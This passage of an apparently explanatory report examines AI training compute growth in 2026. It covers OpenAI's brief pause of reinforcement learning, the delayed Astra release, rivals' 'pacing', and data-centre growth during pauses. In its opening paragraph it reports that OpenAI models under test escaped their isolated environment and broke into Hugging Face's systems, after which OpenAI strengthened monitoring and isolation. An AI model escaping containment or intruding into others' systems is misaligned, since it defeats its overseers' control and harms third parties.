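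OpenAI stopped some training in the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August it also said it would slow work on Astra, a model that hadn't been involved in the break-in, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown.

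OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its training systems. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. That run restarted on 28 August, although OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

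Other companies didn't follow with a general pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one. The leading companies had all come to prefer the word "pacing". If one of them had stopped alone for long, its rivals could have kept advancing the frontier.

These pauses were too short to show up on the chart. At growth of 4.2x a year, compute rises by about 6% in two weeks. Even if OpenAI had paused its largest run as early as mid-July, the six weeks until 28 August would account for about 18%. A developer would have to fall nine months behind to move its model's dot by a factor of three, which is the error Epoch AI allows for its most confident estimates. Restraint in the summer of 2026 also can't explain why nobody was known to have beaten Grok 4's record in the preceding year.

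A pause in training doesn't stop data centres from growing. By November Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from the 1.1 million it had expected for July. A developer that keeps adding chips during a pause can return to the trend by making its next run larger or finishing it sooner. To slow the growth of its training compute, it would have to limit the size of its runs after the chips arrive, or order fewer chips.
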